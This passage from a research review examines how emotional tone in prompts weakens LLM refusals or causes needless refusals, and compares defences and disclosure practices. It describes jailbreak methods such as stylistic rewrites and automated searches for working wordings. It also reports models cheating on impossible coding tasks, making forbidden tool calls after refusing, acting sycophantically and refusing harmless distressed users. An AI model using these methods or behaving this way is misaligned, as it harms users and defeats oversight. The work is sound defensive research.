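A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 44 tests. If the team had treated the two rates as coming from separate sets of requests, *p* would have been about 0.12, because that calculation leaves out which requests changed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found in 40 comparisons that the paired test typically needed less than half as many items as an unpaired test.

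Testing ten tones makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low *p* by chance. Holm's correction compares the smallest of the ten values with 0.05 ÷ 10, or 0.005, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on, and stops at the first value that is too large. If the smallest is 0.023, it is above 0.005, so none of the ten tones has a statistically significant effect. With 24 changed outcomes, the split would need to be at least 20 to 4 to meet the 0.005 threshold. The team could have avoided the correction by naming distress as its only main comparison before the test, but not after.

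This result doesn't show that distress is harmless. The 95% confidence interval before any correction is about 0.5 to 4.3 points, so the data are compatible with a four-point rise, though hard to reconcile with a ten-point one. The team would need roughly 1,200 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 2.4 points after the correction, assuming that outcomes changed at the same rate. Zhou, Yao and colleagues had the same difficulty with 370 requests. Half of their 20 comparisons had 26 or fewer changed outcomes, and only six were still statistically significant after the correction. Most of those six showed a drop in harmful help after rewording.

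Now suppose that 90 requests (18%) fail under at least one of the ten tones, and 75 (15%) fail under at least one of ten neutral paraphrases. Tone then accounts for only three of the nearly 13 points between 18% and the neutral rate of 5.2%.

Two further runs, both adapted from ideas in Kaplan, would check the test itself. The first sends the neutral versions twice, which should give a difference close to zero. The second tests a copy of the model with a known fault, such as a system prompt that tells it to refuse anyone who sounds upset. If the test doesn't detect that fault, it could easily miss a real one. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that can do the calculations, including paired comparisons and corrections for multiple tests.

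### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When they had another model judge whether Gemma's written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. Gemma could answer most of the questions in any template, but the probability-based scores often didn't reflect this.

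This criticism probably explains some of the results on tone, including Llama 2's near-chance accuracy after rude prompts and the voice model SALMONN 7B's high failure rate when researchers looked only for refusal phrases. Rigid scoring can also hide failures. Zhou, Yao and colleagues tried a phrase detector that labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe, while their judge model labelled 8% to 13% unsafe, depending on the wording.

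The criticism doesn't explain every result. Hua and colleagues didn't test tone or refusals. In Dobariya and Kumar's main experiment, the models answered with a single letter, which leaves little for a scoring program to misread. A reply with no letter could still count as a wrong answer, so a team should record such replies separately. When Kim scored agents by their actions, violations still varied with the form of the request.

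Hua and colleagues' own human check also does not rule out real sensitivity. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, that share was 48%. Average accuracy can stay stable while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the flip share would show those changes.

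Replacing a rigid program with a model also makes the result depend on how stable that model's judgments are. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two equivalent instructions and subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself. Rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, but by enough to matter on only two. Judgments were least stable when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from one to five. For a test of tone, asking the judge whether a reply gave real help is probably safer than asking it to rate the reply's harmfulness on a scale. Answers to the simpler question may still be unstable, because the coherence task remained the least stable when the researchers reduced its ratings to two categories.

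## What developers can change

A developer can remove tone before the model reads a message, train the model to respond differently to tone, correct the model's activations while it runs, or add checks outside the model that ignore tone. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from tests on other kinds of wording, such as role-play or requests for a poem, so how well they work against emotional tone is often a guess. Some defences can also make a system ignore distress that it should notice.

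### Tone-neutral rewriting

The most direct defence is tone-neutral rewriting, which Panda and Rai tested. A second model, GPT-4.1 in their tests, rewrites each message in a neutral tone, and the main model receives only the rewritten version. On their stylistic rewrites of HarmBench requests, this reduced Llama 3.3 70B's harmful compliance rate from 63.0% to 14.0%. Averaged across all sixteen models, the rate fell sharply on each of their three collections.

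| Collection | Original requests | Stylistic rewrites | Stylistic rewrites after neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

Panda and Rai argue that these reductions are causal evidence that style itself, rather than incidental paraphrasing, accounts for much of the harmful compliance. The JailbreakHub results weaken that argument. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 49.4% of the original requests, 60.9% of the stylistic rewrites, and only 7.0% after GPT-4.1 rewrote those in a neutral tone. If GPT-4.1 had removed only the added tone, the rate should have returned to about 49%. It must have removed something else too, probably the tricks that many JailbreakHub requests contain, and it may have declined to restate some requests. A better control would paraphrase the stylistic rewrites without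 changing their tone, to show how much paraphrasing alone lowers the rate.

Neutral rewriting did not always remove the effect of tone. On HarmBench, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 21.0% of requests after neutral rewriting, three times its rate for the original wording. If the stylistic rewrites had made the requests themselves milder, a rewriter that preserves meaning would keep the milder request.

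The HarmBench result is hard to judge because it is unclear how many attempts per request the 11.0% allows. The 36.1% probably allows eleven. If the 11.0% does too, neutral rewriting cut the success rate of an attacker with eleven attempts to about that of one plain request, which is impressive. If the 11.0% covers only one version per request, it should be compared with the 7.4% average for a single tone, and neutral rewriting did not reduce the success rate.

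The experiment used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether harmless requests would still get good answers. Panda and Rai also acknowledge testing only single messages and no attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker could target the rewriter, which is itself a language model reading the attacker's text. GPT-4.1 also wrote the stylistic versions, and it may be better at undoing its own embellishments than a person's. In a product, the extra model call would add cost and delay to every message.

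### Training for the same behaviour in any wording

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two versions of it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Both pair a clean prompt, which makes a plain request, with a wrapped version that adds something that should make no difference, such as the user's mistaken opinion or a role-play meant to get past a refusal (a "jailbreak").

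In the first version, the model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then trains it to give that same answer, *y*, to the wrapped one:

$$L_{\text{output}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, so the loss is smallest when the old answer is most likely. The second version compares activations instead of answers:

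$$L_{\text{activation}} = \text{mean}\,\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\text{initial}}(x_{\text{clean}}) \rVert^2$$

The mean covers every layer and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. The activations for the clean prompt, $h_{\text{initial}}$, come from the model before training.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests in two sets of jailbreaks, and how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

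| Training | Harmful compliance, ClearHarm | Harmful compliance, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Matching answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. That set has only 105 requests, but the drop in helpfulness is too large to be chance. The smaller drop on XSTest, ten of 86 requests, is less certain. Irpan and colleagues trained the model only on refusals and expect that adding harmless requests with full answers would make it refuse fewer harmless requests. Some milder training settings reduced helpfulness less, but their safety gains were also smaller.

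A developer would need to try both versions, since neither is clearly better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested both on five reasoning models, including against attacks that adapted to the defence. Matching activations stopped nearly all attacks on most of the models, while matching answers became much less effective against the adaptive attacks. The ranking for Gemini was the opposite.

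A newer method, described in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), trains on answers that the model writes during training instead of a fixed set. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy given only the clean prompt scores every token. Training then makes the model less likely to write tokens that the copy scored as unlikely. After this training, three models adopted users' wrong suggestions 8.1% of the time on average, compared with 15.4% before training and 11.2% with the older method of matching answers.

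The new method also stopped about 99% of adaptive jailbreaks. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's figure for the older method is 87% on average in the abstract but about 95% in the results section. After jailbreak training with the older method, one model, gpt-oss-20b, fell below 10% accuracy on three tests of general ability. The new method preserved much more of that ability, but it takes more computing power.

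None of these experiments used emotional tone. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists sycophancy, jailbreaks and drift in a model's persona as the existing applications. Adapting the method to tone seems straightforward. The clean prompt would be a neutral request, and the wrapped prompt would be a frightened or flattering version of it. Matching activations suits messages that are emotional only in the opening, because the request that follows is the same in both prompts. It is much less suitable when the emotion runs throughout the message, because the two versions may share only their last few tokens.

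Consistency training also copies whatever the model does with the clean prompt, including its mistakes. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18% of harmless requests written in a calm tone. Training it to treat distressed versions the same way would teach it to refuse those requests in both tones, unless the developer first removed or corrected the bad refusals.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, showed that consistency training can worsen a model's existing faults. They deliberately made models sycophantic and then trained them for consistency. Sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points when the training matched activations and 10.0 points when it matched answers. Across their methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama but hardly changed in versions that had already had assistant training.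 They advise developers to fix sycophancy before consistency training and to test for safety again afterwards.

### Safety examples in matching styles

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own examples to make it write in a particular style, and this can weaken its refusals even when every example is harmless. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni et al., 2025, ICLR 2026) found that the danger is greatest when a harmful request uses the style of the training data. For example, a model trained to write poems became more willing to put harmful material into a poem.

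Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few harmful requests with refusals to the training data and words them in the style of the other examples. Most of their tests used 50 such requests and 10,000 ordinary examples. The table shows how training changed Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate, in percentage points. The first three rows use harmful requests in the same style as the training data.

| Training data | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
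|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Dolly, a varied public collection | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |

Adding safety examples in any style helped a great deal. Matching their style to the training data made a large additional difference when that data consisted of poems or legal documents, but almost none when it consisted of lists or a mix of styles. A company whose training data already contains many styles may therefore gain little from matching them.

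These styles are genres and formats, and a request for a poem changes what the user is asking for, so the results may not apply to emotional tone. In the closest evidence, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, and this barely changed their refusals. Still, a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of sympathetic conversations could easily add some in which the chatbot sympathetically refuses a harmful request. It should also add conversations in which distressed users make harmless requests and get full answers. If every distressed user in the safety examples received a refusal, the model might learn to treat distress as a reason to refuse.

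### Training for emotional steadiness

Some models respond to pressure with what looks like distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured this by giving models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejecting every answer. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (no frustration) to 10 (an incoherent breakdown). In conversations with eight replies, more than 70% of replies from Google's Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5. No model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families reached 1%.

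The researchers reduced this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. To get calm answers from Gemma, they added reassuring sentences to the prompts, kept only the calmest replies and then removed the reassurance from the prompts. They paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles. After one pass through these pairs, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3% on average. Gemma was also calmer with other kinds of question and with angry, disappointed and sarcastic users, and its scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

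Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm replies did not reduce the model's frustration, and one variant slightly increased it. Preference training didn't reliably teach the model to recover. When the researchers had it continue replies that were already extremely frustrated, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more for frustration.

This study measured the distress the model expresses. It doesn't show whether the calmer Gemma would be safer under pressure, such as by refusing more harmful requests, cheating less on impossible coding tasks or resisting an urgent email. The steering experiments on Claude are a reason for doubt, because they showed that a model can cheat while writing composed prose. A useful next test would be to run both versions of Gemma on the coding tasks from Ozer and Nti's study.

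Soligo and colleagues considered whether their training had only hidden the distress. Training only the later layers, which are closest to the output, barely reduced frustration, while training a few middle layers worked nearly as well as training every layer. Signs of negative emotion in the middle layers also decreased. These results suggest that the internal state changed along with the wording, at least in Gemma. The researchers warn that a more capable model might learn to conceal such states, and they question whether models should be trained to express almost no emotion.

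Preventing the problem during the original training would be better. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration before assistant training. Assistant training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two, so some existing training methods produce steadier models, although nobody has identified which part of the training is responsible.

### Steering away from needless refusals

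The remedy that Miao and colleagues developed, EmoRSS, targets needless refusals of distressed users. It changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters alone. The researchers first found the layer whose activations best distinguished requests the model would refuse from those it would answer. In that layer they selected 32 features, or recurring patterns of activation, that were most closely aligned with refusal. They measured how much a distressed opening changed these features on average, compared with a calm opening to the same request, and converted the change into a vector, $v_{\text{emo}}$. When a distressed request arrives, the system subtracts a multiple of that vector just before the model writes its first token:

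$$\tilde{h} = h - \rho\, v_{\text{emo}}$$

The original activation is *h*, and ρ sets the strength. A strength of 1 cancels the average change but had little effect, so the researchers used 10 for Qwen3 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the result with other methods that need no training, all on distressed requests. Self-CD and AdaCD make refusal words less likely as the model writes.

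| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: benign refusal | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful compliance | Qwen3 8B: benign refusal | Qwen3 8B: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0% | 22.9% | 0.5% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 15.1% | 2.6% | 41.2% | 0.5% |
| Self-CD | 4.7% | 31.8% | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| AdaCD | 8.3% | 4.7% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| EmoRSS | 7.3% | 0% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

EmoRSS best balances the two error rates. Self-CD prevents more needless refusals, but it also makes the models help with harmful requests far more often. A prompt meant to reduce needless refusals nearly doubled them in Qwen, so telling a model to stay helpful with upset users may not work.

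At 10 or 20 times the measured change, however, EmoRSS does more than cancel the effect of distress. With it, Llama refused 7.3% of harmless requests from distressed users, compared with 18.2% of calm ones. The correction seems to make models less likely to refuse in general, which could eventually weaken refusals of harmful requests. Qwen helped with four of 128 harmful requests, up from one. Llama helped with none, but with so few requests its true rate could still be nearly 3%.

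The side effects also differed between the models. Qwen's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 65.0% to 61.5%, while Llama's rose slightly. Both models gave real answers to more of the 128 distressed users, Llama to 112 instead of 98 and Qwen to 119 instead of 110, but some of the answers no longer expressed sympathy. Of the 61 replies in which Qwen had both acknowledged the distress and answered the question, 18 now only answered the question.

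A company can use EmoRSS only if it can change the model's activations, which normally rules out models it accesses through another company's service. Applying the correction only to distressed users would require a reliable way to detect distress, and an attacker could pretend to be upset to trigger the correction. The published rates cover distressed openings, so a company that applied the correction to everyone would have to test calm and harmful requests again.

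### Checks that don't depend on tone

A separate classifier can check the user's request, the model's reply or both. Checking only the reply helps against tonal manipulation because the classifier's input excludes the user's frightened or flattering message. The classifier can still be wrong when the reply itself is emotional or persuasive.

Panda and Rai's check against human labels gives a rough idea of how many harmful replies a general-purpose judge can miss. GPT-4.1 missed 24 unsafe replies among the 400 checked, or 6% of the total. The published rates for the two models that wrote the replies imply that GPT-4.1 labelled 69 unsafe, about six of them wrongly, so it missed 24 of about 87 that people considered unsafe, more than a quarter. Qwen2.5 72B missed only six but wrongly flagged twelve. Classifiers built for this purpose may do better, but their developers should report the share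 of unsafe replies the classifiers miss as well as their overall agreement with people.

A classifier with a low false alarm rate can still block more harmless replies than harmful ones. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would block about ten harmless replies for each harmful one. A company could have a slower, more accurate model check flagged replies before blocking them. The company should also measure false alarms separately for calm and distressed users, since a classifier trained on alarming material might wrongly flag conversations about fear or self-harm more often.

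Fixed permissions are the most dependable checks for agents. An ordinary program, rather than the model, can let an email assistant draft messages but not send them, or require the user's approval for payments above a set amount. The model may request a payment because an invoice sounds urgent, but the program applies the same rule whatever the tone. Fixed permissions would also have contained the failures in which models refused in words but made forbidden tool calls anyway.

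An agent can still do harm within its permissions. If it may pay up to $500 without approval, an alarming email could lead it to pay a false invoice for $400. Confirmations move the decision to a person, who can also give in to urgency, especially if the agent repeats the sender's alarm when it asks for approval. The program should therefore write the confirmation itself from the details of the tool call, such as the recipient, the amount and whether the user has paid this account before. People may start approving requests without reading them if they are asked too often, so it makes sense to reserve confirmations for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

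Clear rules in the prompt can add to these checks, as they did in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, but the model may not follow them.

### The cost of ignoring distress

Emotion is often part of what a medical or crisis service needs to know. Someone might write that they can't face another day and then ask about the maximum dose of their medication. A rewriter could treat the first part as tone and pass on only the question. The main model might then answer it as routine and miss that the person could be in danger. Every rewriter has to identify which emotional words also state facts, and its worst mistakes would affect the people at greatest risk.

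Consistency training can cause a similar loss more gradually. If a developer trains a model to answer a frightened person exactly as it would a calm one, the model learns not to acknowledge the fear. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method might teach models to ignore too much. EmoRSS leaves the message intact, but it made some replies less sympathetic. Permissions and checks on replies do the least damage of this kind, because the model still reads the original message and can respond to its emotion.

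A model can cause harm both by ignoring a user's distress and by letting it determine the answer. Miao and colleagues point out that people using emergency, medical and counselling services often express strong emotion just when they most need practical help. A frightened person should be as likely to get an answer as a calm one, but the fear can still influence what the answer includes and how the model words it.

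Developers could restate each message in a neutral tone and use the restatement only to decide whether the request is harmful. A classifier would read the restatement, and the main model would read the original message. An error in the restatement could then affect the classifier's decision but wouldn't hide the person's distress from the main model. The main model could still refuse some requests needlessly.

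Developers could also change what consistency training copies. Han and colleagues used their method to teach models to mention safety facts, for example that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The frozen copy had the fact in its system prompt, and the model learned to mention it without the prompt. A developer could instruct the frozen copy to acknowledge distress and answer the question in full. Developers would need to check the trained model for excessive caution. In one example, Han and colleagues instructed the copy not to refuse, but the trained model still began by declining to give a recipe for a toddler. Nobody appears to have tested either design on distressed users.

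### Choosing defences for each product

In an ordinary chatbot, the model's developer is in the best position to act. It can use consistency training on neutral and emotional versions of the same requests, as long as a good share of the requests are harmless and the model's answers to the neutral versions are sound. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't steer its activations and may not be able to train it. The company can still check replies, test whether its system prompt affects refusals, and send a neutral restatement of the user's request to a classifier.

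Agents need limited permissions and confirmation steps first, because these work whether a dangerous request came from an alarmed user, a stranger's email or a simple mistake. Rewriting messages in a neutral tone suits strangers' text better than the user's own. For example, an agent sorting invoices needs the sender, amount and due date, but seldom the sender's panicked tone. The user should still be able to open the original, because some urgent emails describe real emergencies.

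A voice assistant that passes only a transcript to its language model already uses a form of tone-neutral rewriting. This protects the model from manipulation through the sound of a voice, but it also means the model can't detect that a caller is frightened or slurring their words. That is reasonable for an assistant that sets timers. If an assistant handles emergencies, its model should receive the audio, and its developer should test whether the model responds appropriately to it.

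Companion apps and medical or crisis services shouldn't put a rewriter between the user and the model that replies. They need checks for replies that encourage harm, a reliable route to human help, and training examples in which distressed people receive both sympathy and a real answer. Preference training for steadiness may also help, since a chatbot that becomes unstable under criticism can't support someone in crisis well. But a calm chatbot can still give unsafe advice, so the service has to test the safety of its advice separately.

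Rewriting answers in a neutral tone before automatic grading makes sense when only the facts count, such as whether a science answer identifies the right cause. It is unsuitable for essays, because the rewriter could improve or damage the clarity the grader is supposed to assess. A school or company can instead have people re-mark a sample of emotional and unemotional work. If the automatic grades are lower than the human ones mainly for the emotional work, the automatic grader is penalising tone.

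## Whether to publish findings about tone

Researchers who find that a certain tone weakens a model's refusals have to decide how much to publish. There is a strong case for publishing average refusal rates and test methods, because they are of little use to an attacker. There is more reason to withhold wordings that work on a current model, and software that generates such wordings, because they save an attacker real effort.

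*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without details, because a capable person can work those out. Pointing out an especially potent option can create an attention hazard, even if people already know about it. In research on tone, a working prompt could create a data hazard, the claim that fear can weaken refusals could create an idea hazard, and a ranking of tones by effectiveness could create an attention hazard.

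### The case for withholding

Withholding a finding makes sense if it would help attackers, if they wouldn't get it otherwise, if defenders would benefit less or later than attackers, and if secrecy would work. All four conditions are doubtful for findings about tone, though less so for exact wordings.

Even a ranking of tones gives an attacker little help. If the HarmBench rates that Panda and Rai report are comparable and attempts are independent, an attacker would need about ten plain requests for each success, or about seven in the most effective tone. Sending three fewer messages matters mainly when a company restricts accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

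Exact wordings are more useful to someone trying to manipulate a model than general findings are. In the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues, incidental details of wording affected compliance more than the average tactic did. Someone who learns that fear sometimes works still has to find a sentence that works on a particular model, unless that sentence has been published. A published sentence becomes less useful when the developer updates the model, so wordings for withdrawn models are less dangerous than wordings for current ones.

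An attacker would benefit most from software that rewrites requests, sends them and keeps the ones that succeed, because repeated attempts raise success rates far more than any single tone does. An attacker could easily replace the rewriting instruction, since any chatbot can make a sentence sound frightened. Building the software takes more skill, although coding assistants have made it easier.

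Attackers would probably learn the general idea anyway. People plead, flatter and threaten to get their way, and doing so to a chatbot takes no technical skill. Meincke and colleagues call the persuasion tactics they tested universally known. The politeness results reached the general press in October 2025, when Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, in the business magazine Fortune, described the 50-question pilot and included sample phrases. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which links a jailbreak to research on coercive control, gives a similar reason for publishing, which is that jailbreaks already circulate freely among the people who use them but few outsiders have studied them.

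Bostrom warns that discussing a known idea can still do harm, because it can show an adversary which of many options are good. Some dangerous groups are apparently looking for such options. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. But an adversary can try eleven tones in eleven messages, so a published ranking saves little time. Searching through possible sentences takes much longer, which is another reason to protect exact wordings.

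An attacker can use a wording the day it is published, whereas a developer may need months to retrain a model. That is a good reason to tell developers before the public, but it doesn't justify permanent secrecy. Telling only developers also misses many other people who need the finding. If a stressful system prompt weakens a model's refusals, every company that writes system prompts for that model should know, and a researcher has no list of those companies.

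Secrecy would also be hard to maintain, because anyone with a chatbot can rediscover the effect. Clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Still, waiting has the clear advantage that a researcher can publish the result later. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treated every decision to release something as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result.

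### The case for publishing

Developers can test only for weaknesses they know about. The experiments by Miao and colleagues, for example, give them a reason to check whether distressed users get answers. Publishing such findings carries little risk, since an attacker seldom wants a model to refuse harmless requests.

*AVISE* (2026), which describes a framework for testing the security of AI systems, argues that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. That overstates the danger, because large developers can build their own. The argument is more convincing for schools, clinics and small companies, which depend on tests that other people publish.

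Users benefit from knowing that an answer can change with the wording. Kumar, who co-wrote the politeness pilot, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that conversational interfaces have drawbacks and that more structured ones have some value. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article also shows how an early result can mislead. Its headline says that being mean can improve accuracy, but GPT-4o's advantage from rudeness almost vanished when the researchers reran the questions. The article mentioned the small sample and the reliance on one model, but readers who remember only the headline won't learn about the rerun unless someone publishes it.

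Outside researchers need details to check weak claims. Panda and Rai report a rise of up to 57 points in their abstract, but their breakdown by tone suggests much smaller effects. If they had published only the headline figure and withheld the breakdown as a precaution, attackers would have had more reason to try using tone, and defenders would have had a less accurate estimate of the danger.

Kim also published results that complicate the main finding. Kim reported that the differences for urgency were not statistically significant, and ran small additional tests on 20 harmful tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an urgent opening that told the agent to keep to procedures led to violations in 5 of 40 runs, and the comparison opening led to violations in 2 of 40. With Qwen3 8B and its reasoning turned on, there were no violations in 20 urgent runs and one in 20 comparison runs. These samples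 are too small to settle anything, but the results are a reason not to assume that urgency has the same effect in every model.

Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken fragile norms of truthful reporting. He adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Both concerns are reasons for researchers to keep any restrictions narrow and explain them openly. However, Bostrom doesn't conclude that openness is always best. One response he considers is to have outsiders help decide which research to promote, because scholars are likely to favour their own fields.

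### Can developers fix it quickly?

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company that makes the software, waits for a fix and then publishes. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, works best when the company can fix the flaw in every copy of the software.

Tone fits this pattern poorly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, but they disagree with it because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Each side could be right about a different kind of flaw. A filter can learn to recognise a distinctive jailbreak text, but it can't block messages that express fear or urgency without blocking honest ones too. Removing a model's sensitivity to tone probably requires retraining.

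The results for persuasion also suggest that a quick fix is unlikely. Meincke and colleagues found higher compliance in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. These results concern a related weakness, not tone itself.

Developers of open models can't update copies that people have already downloaded, which Maple and colleagues treat as a reason for caution. But publishing a finding about tone adds little risk, since an attacker who has the model also has stronger methods. Companies that run these models need the finding to test their own products, because the developer can't fix their copies for them.

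A fixed waiting period therefore suits findings about tone better than waiting until the model is no longer sensitive to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that embargoes in cybersecurity traditionally lasted a few months. In that time a developer could test its products, revise its system prompts and add checks on replies, even if the model remained sensitive to tone.

### What researchers have released

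Researchers have made very different choices about what to release. Two of the works compared below cover jailbreaks in general, not just tone. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI over several turns, using framings such as an academic setting. Maple and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to eight open models, which raised the average share of unsafe replies from 11% to 19%.

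| Work | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Panda and Rai | Rates by model and by tone, and much of the method for producing the prompts | The benchmark files, which only verified researchers can request, and the full set of harmful replies |
| Kim | Requests, simulated tools, scoring programs and analysis code | Nothing major |
| Meincke and colleagues | Average rates and a shortened example for each principle | The harmful details of the replies in those examples |
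| *ADVERSA* | The types of framing that succeeded | The successful prompts and two of the test objectives, both available to researchers on request |
| Maple and colleagues | Overall results for each model, and results by type of harm and type of attack for all models combined | The specific attacks, prompts and code, and each model's detailed results, except for authorised reviewers |

Panda and Rai's restriction protects less than it seems to, because their paper describes the method in enough detail for readers to rebuild much of the benchmark from public collections. A more consistent choice would have been to publish the instructions for scoring and neutral rewriting, which mainly help defenders, and restrict the material for producing attacks.

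Kim's full release is easier to defend. The openings are ordinary office phrases, the tools are simulated, and most of the task ideas come from an existing test. Other researchers can rerun the whole experiment, and an attacker gets little beyond what a demanding manager might say. Meincke and colleagues shortened the models' replies, which makes sense for requests about drugs because the reply is more dangerous than the request.

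*ADVERSA* withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers, but it notified none of the three companies because the framings were already well known. These decisions are hard to reconcile. If a prompt is withheld because it could help attackers, the company that has to defend against it should receive a copy.

Sometimes a researcher can't withhold the wording. *Blind Compliance* closely analyses the language of one jailbreak and couldn't have made its argument without reproducing the text. The jailbreak's creator had already claimed it in public, so reprinting it probably added little risk.

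### Telling developers first

A researcher who wants to warn developers first needs somewhere to send the report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even resolved flaws without the company's consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request and received only an automated reply.

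Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is a better example. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

Few findings about tone would fit any of these programmes. A one-point rise in harmful compliance is unlikely to earn a bounty, and a needless refusal of a frightened user isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of "flaw" broad enough to include both. It covers any conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a policy, even an implicit one, on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

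Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. In response, they built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, flaw databases and coordinating bodies. That would suit findings about tone, since the same stressful stories weakened refusals in models from several companies.

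Longpre and colleagues also found that most forms ask for the model's name but not for its version or how the reporter gained access to it. A report about tone needs those details, along with the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts per request and the results for a neutrally worded version of each request.

Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting shared reports of unfixed flaws in one place would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. FLARE-AI can't make developers act on the reports they receive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade reports, notify every affected company at the same time and set an embargo. The organisation would later publish how long each company took to fix its flaws, giving companies a reason to respond.

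### Publishing rates and holding back prompts

Maple and colleagues provide the most detailed example of a compromise. They publish their scoring rules, their measured error rates and combined results for each type of attack, and authorised reviewers can inspect the rest. They decided to publish detailed results for individual models only with margins of error, but their automated judge makes too many mistakes for this, so they withheld those results. Much of the research on tone would not meet the same standard, because it reports differences of one or two points without accounting for errors in judging.

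Holding back prompts can also keep a test useful. If the prompts are public, a developer can train a model on them and improve its score without making it safer in general. For example, a model trained on eleven published tones might still respond badly to a twelfth.
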